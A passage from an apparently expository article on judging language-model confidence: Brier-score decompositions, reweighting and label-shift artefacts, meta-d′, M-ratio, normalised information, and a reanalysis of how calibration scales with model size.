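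The two orders give different results because the changes interact. Higher confidence helps only if the answers are mostly right. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that the original Oaxaca–Blinder scheme assigns this joint effect entirely to one factor or the other. Here the joint effect is a gain of 0.18, twice the gap between the models. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports the interaction separately. Starting from B, it would give an accuracy effect of zero, a confidence effect of −0.09 and an interaction of 0.18.

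Economists call this the index number problem, and it can change conclusions in real data too. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied deaths among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates. The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' measurements at admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference group, they reduced it by 0.7 points, though this figure was not statistically significant. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 of 139 subsets of the data, but only two of those reversals were significant at the 5% level.

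The usual remedy is to average the results from the two directions. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists others, such as weighting by group size or fitting a single regression to both groups. Quintero and colleagues object that each of these choices is also arbitrary, and that averaging two effects with opposite signs hides their disagreement. They recommend reporting both directions.

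For Brier scores it is easy to see when the direction matters. If both models had the same accuracy t, A's advantage from confidence would be

t(B1_B − B1_A) + (1 − t)(B0_B − B0_A)

This is a straight line in t, and Kitagawa's average is its value halfway between the two accuracies. For the invented models it equals 0.60t − 0.39, so A's confidence is better above 65% accuracy and B's is better below. If one model has both the lower B1 and the lower B0, its confidence is better at every accuracy, and both orders give the same sign. But a model that is more confident about everything has a lower B1 and a higher B0, so the line crosses zero. If it crosses between the two models' accuracies, the orders give opposite signs.

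### Why reweighting makes a calibrated model look overconfident

Yang and colleagues apply this idea by reweighting the more accurate model's answers to match the weaker model's accuracy. To move a model from accuracy a to a target t, they weight every correct answer by t/a and every wrong answer by (1 − t)/(1 − a). Of the two orders, this is the one that compares confidence at the lower accuracy. With this method, B ranks as the better calibrated of the two invented models, even though A has the better raw score and both are perfectly calibrated.

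This result is wrong because reweighting changes the proportion of wrong answers but leaves the confidence of right and wrong answers as it was. If a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, its average confidence would also have to fall to 50% for it to stay calibrated. Reweighting model A instead creates a model with 80% confidence and 50% accuracy.

The same thing happens to a model whose confidence carries some information. Moving the 100-answer example from 80% to 50% accuracy gives each correct answer a weight of 0.625 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.5:

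| Confidence | Correct answers, weighted | Wrong answers, weighted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 × 0.625 = 28.1 | 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 35 × 0.625 = 21.9 | 15 × 2.5 = 37.5 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Reweighting raises ECE from zero to 0.28. The first group then has 41% of the weight and a gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy, and the second has 59% of the weight and a gap of 0.33. All of this error is overconfidence caused by the change in weights.

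The size of this artefact follows from a formula that Yang and colleagues derive for overconfident models. Let μ1 be the average confidence of the correct answers and μ0 that of the wrong ones. When a calibrated model is reweighted from accuracy a down to t, its ECE becomes

ECE = (a − t) × (1 − μ1 + μ0)

In the example, μ1 is 0.8125 and μ0 is 0.75, which gives 0.3 × 0.9375 ≈ 0.28. For a calibrated model, μ1 − μ0 equals the Brier skill score, because both are the variance of confidence divided by a(1 − a), so the formula simplifies to (a − t) × (1 − skill). A calibrated model with a skill of 0.5 would appear 15 points overconfident after the same reweighting, and only a model with perfect skill would show no overconfidence. Reweighting a calibrated model to a higher accuracy makes it look underconfident by (t − a) × (1 − skill).

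Reweighting also stops the Brier score from being proper. Under the weights above, a wrong answer counts four times as much as a right one, so a model with a 90% chance of being right gets its best expected score by reporting 69%. The reweighted score rewards a model for reporting confidence as if it were right half the time, even though it was not on the questions it was given.

### Label shift

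Statisticians call this situation *label shift*. Under the definition in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), the proportions of the classes change, but the cases within each class look the same as before. The paper's medical example is a classifier built in ordinary times and used in a pandemic, when more people have the disease but its symptoms are the same. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas took the best possible classifier for two equally common classes and then made one class four times as common as the other. The classifier had been perfectly calibrated before the change but was not afterward. By Bayes' rule, a case to which it assigned a 50% chance of belonging to the more common class now had an 80% chance.

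Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction. Applied to a model's confidence, it turns c into

c′ = (t/a)c / [(t/a)c + ((1 − t)/(1 − a))(1 − c)]

This is simpler with odds. Going from 80% correct to 50% correct takes the odds of a right answer from 4 to 1 down to even, so the odds for every answer are also divided by four. A confidence of 0.9, or 9 to 1, becomes 9 to 4, which is 0.69. A confidence of 0.7 becomes 0.37. These are the accuracies in the last column of the table. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment for medical classifiers as a constant shift in the logarithm of the odds.

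One could therefore repair the comparison by correcting the confidence values after reweighting. Models A and B would then tie at either accuracy, because the correction turns A's 80% into 50% and B's 50% into 80%. The 100-answer model would have a Brier score of 0.225 at 50% accuracy, against 0.308 without the correction. But this repair assumes that the model would adjust its confidence to the whole fall in accuracy. A model whose confidence is always 90% would not, so its true ECE at 50% accuracy is 0.40. Plain reweighting reproduces this value exactly, while the corrected version would treat the model's confidence as 69% and give an ECE of 0.19.

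Reweighting is right for a model whose confidence doesn't depend on how hard the questions are, but wrong for one that is less confident on harder questions. Using it to find out which kind of model you have therefore means assuming part of the answer.

Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that, among answers with the same correctness, the distribution of confidence is comparable across the change in accuracy. They justify the weights by analogy with medical studies, where researchers reweight patients to remove the influence of a *confounder*, something that affects both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. In the analogy, the model is the treatment and correctness is the confounder. The analogy is imperfect because correctness is a result of the choice of model, not a cause of it. Adjusting for correctness can therefore remove part of the difference the comparison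 was meant to measure.

The causal assumption behind label shift doesn't fit well either. A disease causes its symptoms, so we can reasonably expect the symptoms to stay the same when the disease spreads. But being correct doesn't cause a model to be confident. Both depend on whether the model knows the answer, and harder questions can lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose the 100-answer model were given a harder set, gave 20 answers at 0.9 confidence and 80 at 0.7, and stayed calibrated. Its accuracy would fall to 74%. Its average confidence would fall from 0.81 to 0.75 when right and from 0.75 to 0.72 when wrong, whereas reweighting would have left both averages unchanged.

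### Selecting questions by outcome

Another way to equalise accuracy is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Yang and colleagues use this as a stricter check, because the two models then have the same outcome on every remaining question. This method uses no explicit weights, but dropping questions changes the proportions of right and wrong answers in the same way that weighting does.

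Saerens and colleagues describe a medical version of the problem, in which a case-control study recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A classifier trained on that sample learns that half of all people are ill, so its probabilities are wrong for the general population. The correction works if the researchers chose people only by whether they were ill, which is the same operation as selecting a model's answers by whether they were correct.

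Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. A gets 80 right, and B gets 50 right, all of them among A's 80. Each model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, 80% for A and 50% for B, so both are perfectly calibrated. They are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 20, so the selected set has 70 questions and an accuracy of 71% for each model. On this set A looks overconfident, with an ECE of 0.09, and B looks underconfident, with an ECE of 0.21. When A was reweighted to B's accuracy, B had the lower ECE, 0 against 0.30. The two methods of controlling for accuracy therefore rank the models in opposite order.

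The result also depends on which questions each model gets right. If B's 50 right answers were spread evenly across the questions, 40 of them would fall among A's 80 right answers and 10 among A's 20 wrong ones. The models would then both be right on 40 questions and both be wrong on 10, so each would have an accuracy of 80% on those 50 questions. On that subset, A would look perfectly calibrated and B would look 30 points underconfident.

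With real models, selection probably changes more than the proportions of right and wrong answers. Questions that a second model also gets right are likely to be easier than average, and questions it also gets wrong are likely to be harder. If the first model's confidence reflects difficulty, its selected right answers will have higher confidence than the right answers left out, and its selected wrong answers will have lower confidence than the wrong answers left out. The model would then appear to separate right answers from wrong ones better than it did on the full set.

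### When the two splits disagree

Murphy's split and the B1/B0 split both start from a table of how often each confidence value occurs with a right or a wrong answer. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) describes two ways to factor such a table. Applied to this table, the *calibration-refinement* factorization uses how often each confidence value occurs and how often the answers given with that confidence are right. The *likelihood-base rate* factorization uses how often answers are right and how often each confidence value occurs among right answers and among wrong ones. Murphy's three terms belong to the first factorization, and B1, B0 and accuracy belong to the second.

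Murphy's uncertainty term and the B1/B0 split measure the effect of a change in accuracy under different assumptions. Murphy's term, the score for always reporting average accuracy, assumes that confidence changes to match accuracy. The B1/B0 split assumes that the model's confidence stays the same as before on right answers and on wrong answers. The table compares the two on five invented changes, with numbers showing improvements in the Brier score. For the B1/B0 split, it uses the average of the two orders.

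| Change | Total gain | Murphy: uncertainty | Murphy: reliability and resolution | B1/B0: accuracy | B1/B0: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From always 50%, right 50%, to always 80%, right 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| From always 50%, right 50%, to the 100-answer model | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.079 | 0.021 |
| Always 90%, from 50% to 80% right | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Always 90%, from 20% to 80% right | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
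| Right 50%, from always 90% to always 50% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

When accuracy doesn't change, as in the last row, the splits agree and the order makes no difference. They also agree in the first row, as they must for any two calibrated models that each use a single confidence value. This agreement partly answers the objection that Kitagawa's average merely cancels two errors. That answer is weaker in the second row, where the better model has some separation. There the average attributes 0.021 to confidence, about twice Murphy's figure, and the two orders it averages give a loss of 0.06 and a gain of 0.10.

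The two splits disagree most in the fourth row, where a(1 − a) is 0.16 for both models. Murphy's split attributes the whole improvement to reliability, while the B1/B0 split, in either order, attributes it all to accuracy. The B1/B0 split describes this case better because confidence never changed. For the calibrated models in the first row, Murphy's split gives the sensible answer without averaging, while a single order of the B1/B0 split can attribute a worsening or an improvement of 0.09 to confidence.

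Reporting B1 and B0 alongside accuracy would let readers check how much depends on the choice. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's method needs only the published rates, not individual records. For a Brier score, readers need just these three numbers per model to calculate the decomposition in both orders, the accuracy at which the advantage switches from one model to the other, and the Brier skill score.

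## Can alignment be measured independently of accuracy?

Splitting a Brier score requires an assumption about how a model's confidence would change if its accuracy did. An alternative is to look for a measure of separation that accuracy doesn't affect. No such measure can exist for level, because level is the match between confidence and accuracy. Many candidates come from psychology, where researchers want to compare how well people judge their own answers on tasks of different difficulty. Psychologists call the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking *metacognition*, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to measure it in language models.

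### AUROC still depends on the questions

AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. It is independent of accuracy in one sense, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Counting every wrong answer twice, for example, would lower accuracy but leave AUROC unchanged.

In practice, though, accuracy often falls because the questions get harder, and harder questions change how often the model uses each confidence value. The calibrated 100-answer model from the earlier sections gave half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.7, for an AUROC of 0.656. On the harder set, it gave 20 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 80 a confidence of 0.7, and was still right 90% and 70% of the time at those values. Its AUROC fell to 0.583 because it gave fewer answers the higher confidence.

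### Skill at the task limits how good confidence can be

Servajean and Servajean (2026) make a more general objection to AUROC in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. A model's skill at a task determines how much information it has for judging its own answers, so a higher AUROC may only reflect more skill. They measure skill with *d′* ("d prime"), a quantity from signal detection theory.

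One task with two possible answers is deciding whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model evidence x, a number that tends to be higher for written sentences. The values of x follow one bell-shaped (normal) distribution for speech and another for writing. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between their averages. The model answers "written" whenever x is above some threshold.

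Nobody can observe x, but the model's errors reveal d′. The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the model calls written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that it calls written. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If it became readier to answer "written", the two rates might rise to 93% and 31%. Accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%, but d′ would still be 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. Unlike accuracy, d′ is unaffected by a preference for one answer.

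The same evidence also indicates how likely the answer is to be right, because a value of x far from the threshold leaves less room for doubt. An *ideal observer* converts this evidence into confidence without losing any of it. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common and the threshold is midway between the averages, the ideal confidence at a distance |x| from the threshold is

c = 1/(1 + e^(−d′|x|))

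With a d′ of 2, confidence is 0.5 at the threshold and 0.88 one unit away from it. An ideal observer always makes the best possible use of its evidence, yet its AUROC rises with its skill:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

*Meta-d′* uses this relation in reverse. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have the same AUROC, so the model's meta-d′ is about 1. In practice, researchers fit the whole pattern of ratings, not just AUROC. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which is 0.5 in this example. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answer. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence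 arrives after the answer.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. With each answer they gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5. There were 20,000 trials per model for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others. These are six of the nine results:

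| Model and task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

GPT-5's AUROC varied with its d′ across tasks, but its M-ratio did not change significantly. Across all nine results, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

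That reversal compares different models on different tasks. When the three models did the same task, AUROC and M-ratio led to much the same conclusions, so AUROC seems riskier for comparisons across benchmarks than within one. Even within one task, differences in skill can account for much of a gap in AUROC. On the missing "the" task, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.77 and the other two models were below 0.57, but GPT-5's d′ was also more than twice theirs. Its lead in M-ratio (0.83 against 0.71 and 0.69) was too uncertain to count as practically important.

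M-ratio can also make confidence look more useful than it is. Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 on the missing "the" is moderate, but its AUROC of 0.55 is barely above chance. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 and finely graded confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Part of the difference probably comes from coarse ratings, because Mistral used essentially two points of the five-point scale outside the first task. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, criticises M-ratio for not explicitly accounting for how many levels of confidence someone can distinguish. M-ratio is therefore better for measuring how well a model uses its evidence than how much a user learns from its ratings.

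The best test of whether M-ratio removes the effect of skill comes from experiments on people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on existing data from two-choice perception experiments. An ideal measure should not change when the images become easier to see. From the hardest to the easiest condition, AUROC rose by 2.29 standard deviations on average and meta-d′ by 2.47, while M-ratio fell by only 0.18. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it worked less well, and the resulting measure fell by 0.58.

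M-ratio thus slightly overcorrects. It also becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, and Rahnev advises keeping d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy. Its test-retest reliability between days was only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. Rahnev still recommends it as the default because none of the other measures was clearly better.

### Open questions have no d′

All of this applies to choices between two categories, but many questions people ask language models are open-ended. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. In the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, from March 2026, Cacioli treated right and wrong answers as the two categories and confidence as the evidence for telling them apart.

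This made M-ratio nearly meaningless, because d′ and meta-d′ now came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which put their ratio close to 1 by construction. Models still differed because the theory assumes that confidence is equally spread out among right and wrong answers, and some models depart from that assumption more than others. M-ratio ranked the models almost exactly by how unequal this spread was, with a correlation of 0.95. Cacioli dropped M-ratio in the second version, dated 15 July 2026, and the finding about which models had the better confidence was reversed.

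The same method had also given erratic results in Cacioli's *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions twice, with its weights stored at a different numerical precision each time. Its M-ratio on arts and literature went from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest. The subjects' ranking by AUROC was the same both times. Every d′ was between 0.37 and 0.89, below Rahnev's recommended minimum, and because the M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, these low values magnified small changes.

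Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling open-ended answers as right or wrong may break the assumptions behind meta-d′. They recommend using meta-d′ wherever it applies and, where it doesn't, being cautious when comparing conditions with different accuracy.

### Normalised information

Cacioli's replacement comes from Dayan, and asks how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Before anyone sees the confidence, the uncertainty is the entropy of correctness, in bits:

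H(correct) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

Grouping the answers by confidence and averaging the entropy within the groups gives the uncertainty that remains, H(correct | confidence). The difference between the two is the *mutual information* between confidence and correctness. Dividing by the initial entropy gives

normalised information = [H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)] / H(correct)

The 100-answer model is right 80% of the time, so the entropy is 0.722 bits before its confidence is considered. The entropy is 0.469 bits among answers given with 0.9 confidence and 0.881 bits among those given with 0.7, an average of 0.675 bits. Knowing the model's confidence therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.047 bits, or 6.5%.

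This measure is the log score's resolution divided by its uncertainty term, so for a calibrated model it equals the log score's version of the skill score. It doesn't require d′ or an assumption about bell curves. It also ignores the level of confidence, because it depends only on how the answers are grouped, not on the confidence values attached to the groups. Like resolution, it would reward a model that was always more confident when wrong, as Fitousi (2025) points out in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*.

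Dividing by entropy removes only one effect of accuracy, that a model with few mistakes leaves little uncertainty to reduce. Normalised information still rises with skill, from 0.06 at a d′ of 1 to 0.19 at 2 and 0.32 at 3 for the ideal observer in the earlier table. Dayan also proposed dividing by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would have, but that again requires a d′. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* uses the entropy version but describes it as not "fully accuracy-independent". It cites an alternative by Meyen and colleagues that accounts for the least and the most information possible at a given accuracy.

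There is some disagreement about whether the measure suits open questions. Cacioli cites Fitousi in support of using it for any number of alternatives, but Fitousi writes that Dayan's original measure does not readily apply beyond two choices, and proposes a modified one. The original can be calculated for open questions because it needs only a grade and a confidence for each answer. The modified version compares responses with the stimuli that produced them, which makes sense only when the same fixed set of stimuli and responses keeps recurring.

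### Four models compared

Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens and sorted the values into eight bins. Chance creates some apparent information, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times, measured the information that remained, and subtracted it.

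In the July 15 version of the paper, less accurate models had more informative confidence. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between accuracy and normalised information was −1.00. Mistral, the least accurate model, had 42.7% accuracy and 0.328 information, compared with 60.0% and 0.143 for Gemma, the most accurate. The paper reported the same order on Natural Questions, although its table had the two Llama models the other way round.

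Cacioli did not conclude that weaker models are better at self-monitoring. A less accurate model makes more obvious mistakes, which tend to have low confidence. A better model's remaining mistakes may be near misses that look just like right answers, which would lower the information in its confidence even if its self-monitoring were equally good. For the ideal observer, greater skill has the opposite effect, so higher accuracy could raise or lower the measure.

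Four models are also weak evidence, as Cacioli acknowledges, because they would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. The July 15 figures are from before the regrading described earlier, which raised some models' measured accuracy much more than others', so the order may be different after regrading.

Grading errors can create such a relation. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. It is confident in 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and unsure about the other 40, half of which are right. Its normalised information is 0.02. If the grader misses ten of the right answers the model was unsure about, perhaps because they are buried in long sentences, measured accuracy falls to 50% and normalised information rises to 0.12. The grading errors alone make the model look less accurate but better at judging itself. They also raise its AUROC, from 0.58 to 0.70.

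Normalising by entropy also did not change the ranking in this study. In the July 15 version, AUROC ranked the four models in the same order because their accuracies were between 43% and 60%, which put their entropies within 2.4% of each other. The correction matters more when models differ widely in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that is right half the time.

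### Changing accuracy within one model

Comparisons between four models can't separate accuracy from everything else that differs between them. Varying the sampling temperature comes closer, because the model and the questions stay the same. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. (Temperature scaling, a separate technique, adjusts the confidence and leaves the answers alone.)

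Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose for all four models, but normalised information hardly changed for three of them. In the July 15 version, it varied by at most 0.025 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for those three, and by 0.101 for Llama-3-Base. This is evidence that accuracy can change while separation stays the same, and it is stronger than the evidence from comparing models. But it only covers mistakes caused by random sampling. Harder questions cause a different kind of mistake, and separation may not be as stable for them.

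### Answering only half the questions

A more practical test of separation is *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only the questions where its confidence is high. If it keeps the more confident half, the gain is its accuracy on that half minus its overall accuracy. The 100-answer model would keep its answers at 0.9, which would raise its accuracy from 80% to 90%, a gain of ten points. A model whose confidence carried no information would gain nothing.

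In Cacioli's July 15 figures, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 70.7% on the half of its answers that it kept, a gain of 28.0 points. Llama-3-Base gained 25.3 points and Gemma 17.4. The gains had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the models' normalised information, but with only four models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six.

A large gain does not make a model the best choice. In the July 15 figures, Gemma had the smallest gain but was right on 77.4% of the half it kept, against 70.7% for Mistral, because its accuracy started higher, at 60.0%.

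The gain also depends on accuracy. The half that a model keeps can't be more than 100% right, and it can't contain more right answers than the model gave in total. The largest possible gain therefore equals the model's accuracy if that is below 50%, and 100% minus its accuracy otherwise. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the July 15 figures, Gemma achieved 44% of its largest possible gain and Mistral 66%, so this limit doesn't explain the difference between them.

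## Do larger models have better-aligned confidence, or only more correct answers?

A study of 29 models with 109 million to 12 billion parameters raised the suspicion that calibration improves mainly because models get more answers right. Kissling and colleagues published accuracy, adaptive calibration error and Brier scores for most of these models, which is enough data to test that suspicion.

### A probe of 7,731 facts

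The study uses BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts from the database Wikidata, such as where a person died. Each fact has a list of possible answers, which the researchers turn into sentences such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They count the sentence with the highest probability under the model as the model's answer. Most kinds of fact have 6.5 options on average, but some have 60.

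Because the models choose between complete sentences, the researchers can compare two types of model. Twenty-one are *causal* models, like those behind chatbots, which predict each token from the tokens before it. The other eight, such as BERT, are *masked* models, which predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. Masked models don't directly give the probability of a whole sentence, so the researchers hide its tokens one at a time and add up their log probabilities.

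The simplest measure of confidence, which Kissling and colleagues call *base confidence*, rescales the probabilities of the candidate sentences to add up to 1 and takes the largest. *Margin confidence* subtracts the second-largest probability from the largest. *Average confidence* uses five wordings of each sentence. It adds up the base confidence of the wordings that lead to the chosen answer and divides by five, so disagreement between wordings lowers it.

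Base confidence was consistently too high. For the causal models, its adaptive calibration error averaged 0.213, compared with 0.107 for margin confidence. Average confidence was the best calibrated overall, with an error of 0.024 for OPT-6.7B, a causal model from Meta. In most families, larger models had lower calibration errors and Brier scores. Across models, the calibration error of both margin and average confidence fell as accuracy rose. The conclusion that accuracy drives the gains is based on this correlation.

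### Accuracy grew faster than confidence

From OPT-125M to OPT-6.7B, accuracy rises from 15.6% to 42.8%, and the Brier score of base confidence improves from 0.241 to 0.187. The uncertainty term in Murphy's split, a(1 − a), rises from 0.132 to 0.245 as accuracy approaches 50%, which alone would worsen the Brier score by 0.113. Reliability and resolution must therefore have improved the score by 0.167, about three times the total gain of 0.054. By this calculation, better alignment accounts for more than the whole improvement, which seems to contradict Kissling and colleagues.

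The largest OPT model is better calibrated than the smallest, apparently because it is more accurate, even though it is also more confident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to the error gives average confidence. For OPT, this gives an average confidence of 0.46 for the smallest model and 0.58 for the largest. Confidence rose by 13 percentage points and accuracy by 27, so the gap between them halved. If average confidence had stayed at 0.46, the gap would have shrunk to 3 points.

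The table repeats the calculation for the smallest and largest models in five causal families. Average confidence, a(1 − a) and skill are recomputed from the published figures, assuming that every bin is overconfident.

| Model | Accuracy | Adaptive calibration error | Average confidence | Brier | a(1 − a) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.156 | 0.299 | 0.46 | 0.241 | 0.132 | −0.83 |
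| OPT-6.7B | 0.428 | 0.154 | 0.58 | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.500 | 0.113 | 0.61 | 0.162 | 0.250 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.624 | 0.077 | 0.70 | 0.133 | 0.235 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.155 | 0.395 | 0.55 | 0.303 | 0.131 | −1.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.539 | 0.193 | 0.73 | 0.185 | 0.248 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.376 | 0.170 | 0.55 | 0.190 | 0.235 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.086 | 0.71 | 0.130 | 0.235 | 0.45 |
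| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.216 | 0.247 | 0.46 | 0.218 | 0.169 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.510 | 0.114 | 0.62 | 0.155 | 0.250 | 0.38 |

Average confidence rose with model size in every family, but only by about 50% to 70% as much as accuracy did. The Brier skill score also rose in every family.

Both results are correct because they concern different questions. Under Murphy's split, a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy counts as better alignment whether confidence fell or accuracy rose, as with the earlier model that always reports 90%. Average confidence shows which of the two changed. In these families, confidence was already too high, and the gap shrank because accuracy rose towards it.

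So far this concerns level. To see whether the confidence also became more informative, we can use the fact that the average of a set of squares equals the square of their average plus their variance:

Brier = (average confidence − accuracy)² + variance of (c − y)

From OPT-125M to OPT-6.7B, the average-gap term fell from 0.089 to 0.024. This improved the score by 0.066, which is more than the total gain. The variance term rose from 0.152 to 0.163, worsening the score by 0.012. If each model had given all its answers the same confidence, the variance term would equal a(1 − a) and would have risen by 0.113. Differences in confidence between answers therefore offset most of that increase.

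If we subtract each model's average overconfidence from all its confidence values and recompute its skill score, the larger models still score higher in all five families. The score rises from −0.15 for OPT-125M to 0.33 for OPT-6.7B, from −0.12 to 0.41 for Gemma 3, and from 0.31 to 0.48 for Llama. The larger models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy.

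Better separation probably accounts for some of that remaining advantage, but the figures can't show how much. A negative score for a small model could also mean that its confidence varies too widely, even if its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. AUROC would distinguish these cases, but Kissling and colleagues report selective prediction instead. Their results show that the confidence is useful for at least some models. With Gemma-7B, rejecting answers whose average confidence is below 0.1 raises accuracy by about 15 points and removes less than 30% of the questions.

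The accuracy and the Brier score in these calculations may not come from the same answers. The published accuracies are averages over all five wordings, whereas base confidence uses a single wording. A moderate mismatch wouldn't change the main result. If each OPT model's accuracy on the single wording were up to three points above or below its average, the uncertainty term would still rise by 0.09 to 0.14. The calibration errors don't depend on the published accuracies.

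The calculation would be unreliable for average confidence, because when the five wordings lead to different answers, the researchers choose the one with the lowest base confidence. The chosen answers may have a lower accuracy than the published figure, so their uncertainty term is unknown.

### Why the correlation is partly built in

An overconfident model's calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so error and accuracy are almost inevitably correlated. If average confidence rises by β points for each point of accuracy across a group of such models, calibration error changes by β − 1 points. When confidence doesn't change, β is 0 and the error falls by one point for each point of accuracy. The error is uncorrelated with accuracy only if confidence rises exactly as fast as accuracy, so that β is 1.

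If accuracy and average confidence varied equally but independently across models, accuracy and calibration error would still have a strong correlation, −0.71. A negative correlation therefore shows only that average confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy, and confidence may even stay the same or fall.

Accuracy also limits how large the error can be. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, 1 − a. This limit is 0.70 for a model that is right 30% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Dividing the error by this limit partly corrects for accuracy. The error falls from 35% of the limit for OPT-125M to 27% for OPT-6.7B, a much smaller improvement than the fall in the raw error from 0.299 to 0.154.

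Kissling and colleagues' second dataset shows the built-in effect more clearly. In Wiki-FACTOR, the model chooses between one true and three false continuations of a passage. From OPT-125M to OPT-6.7B, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 49.3% and the calibration error fell from 0.505 to 0.323. Adding the two gives an average confidence of 0.80 for the smallest model and 0.82 for the largest, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed almost entirely because accuracy rose. The largest model's Brier score was 0.377, far worse than the 0.250 it would have got by always reporting its average accuracy.

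On the same dataset, the correlation was reversed for Qwen3.5. From the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 59.0%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.189 to 0.284. Calibration error rises with accuracy when confidence stays too low. If these models were underconfident throughout, their average confidence was only 0.27 to 0.31, close to the minimum of 0.25 for the top choice among four options. According to the paper, averaging token log probabilities instead of summing them produces nearly uniform confidence on this dataset. The researchers report summing them, but the Qwen3.5 figures look more like the result of averaging.

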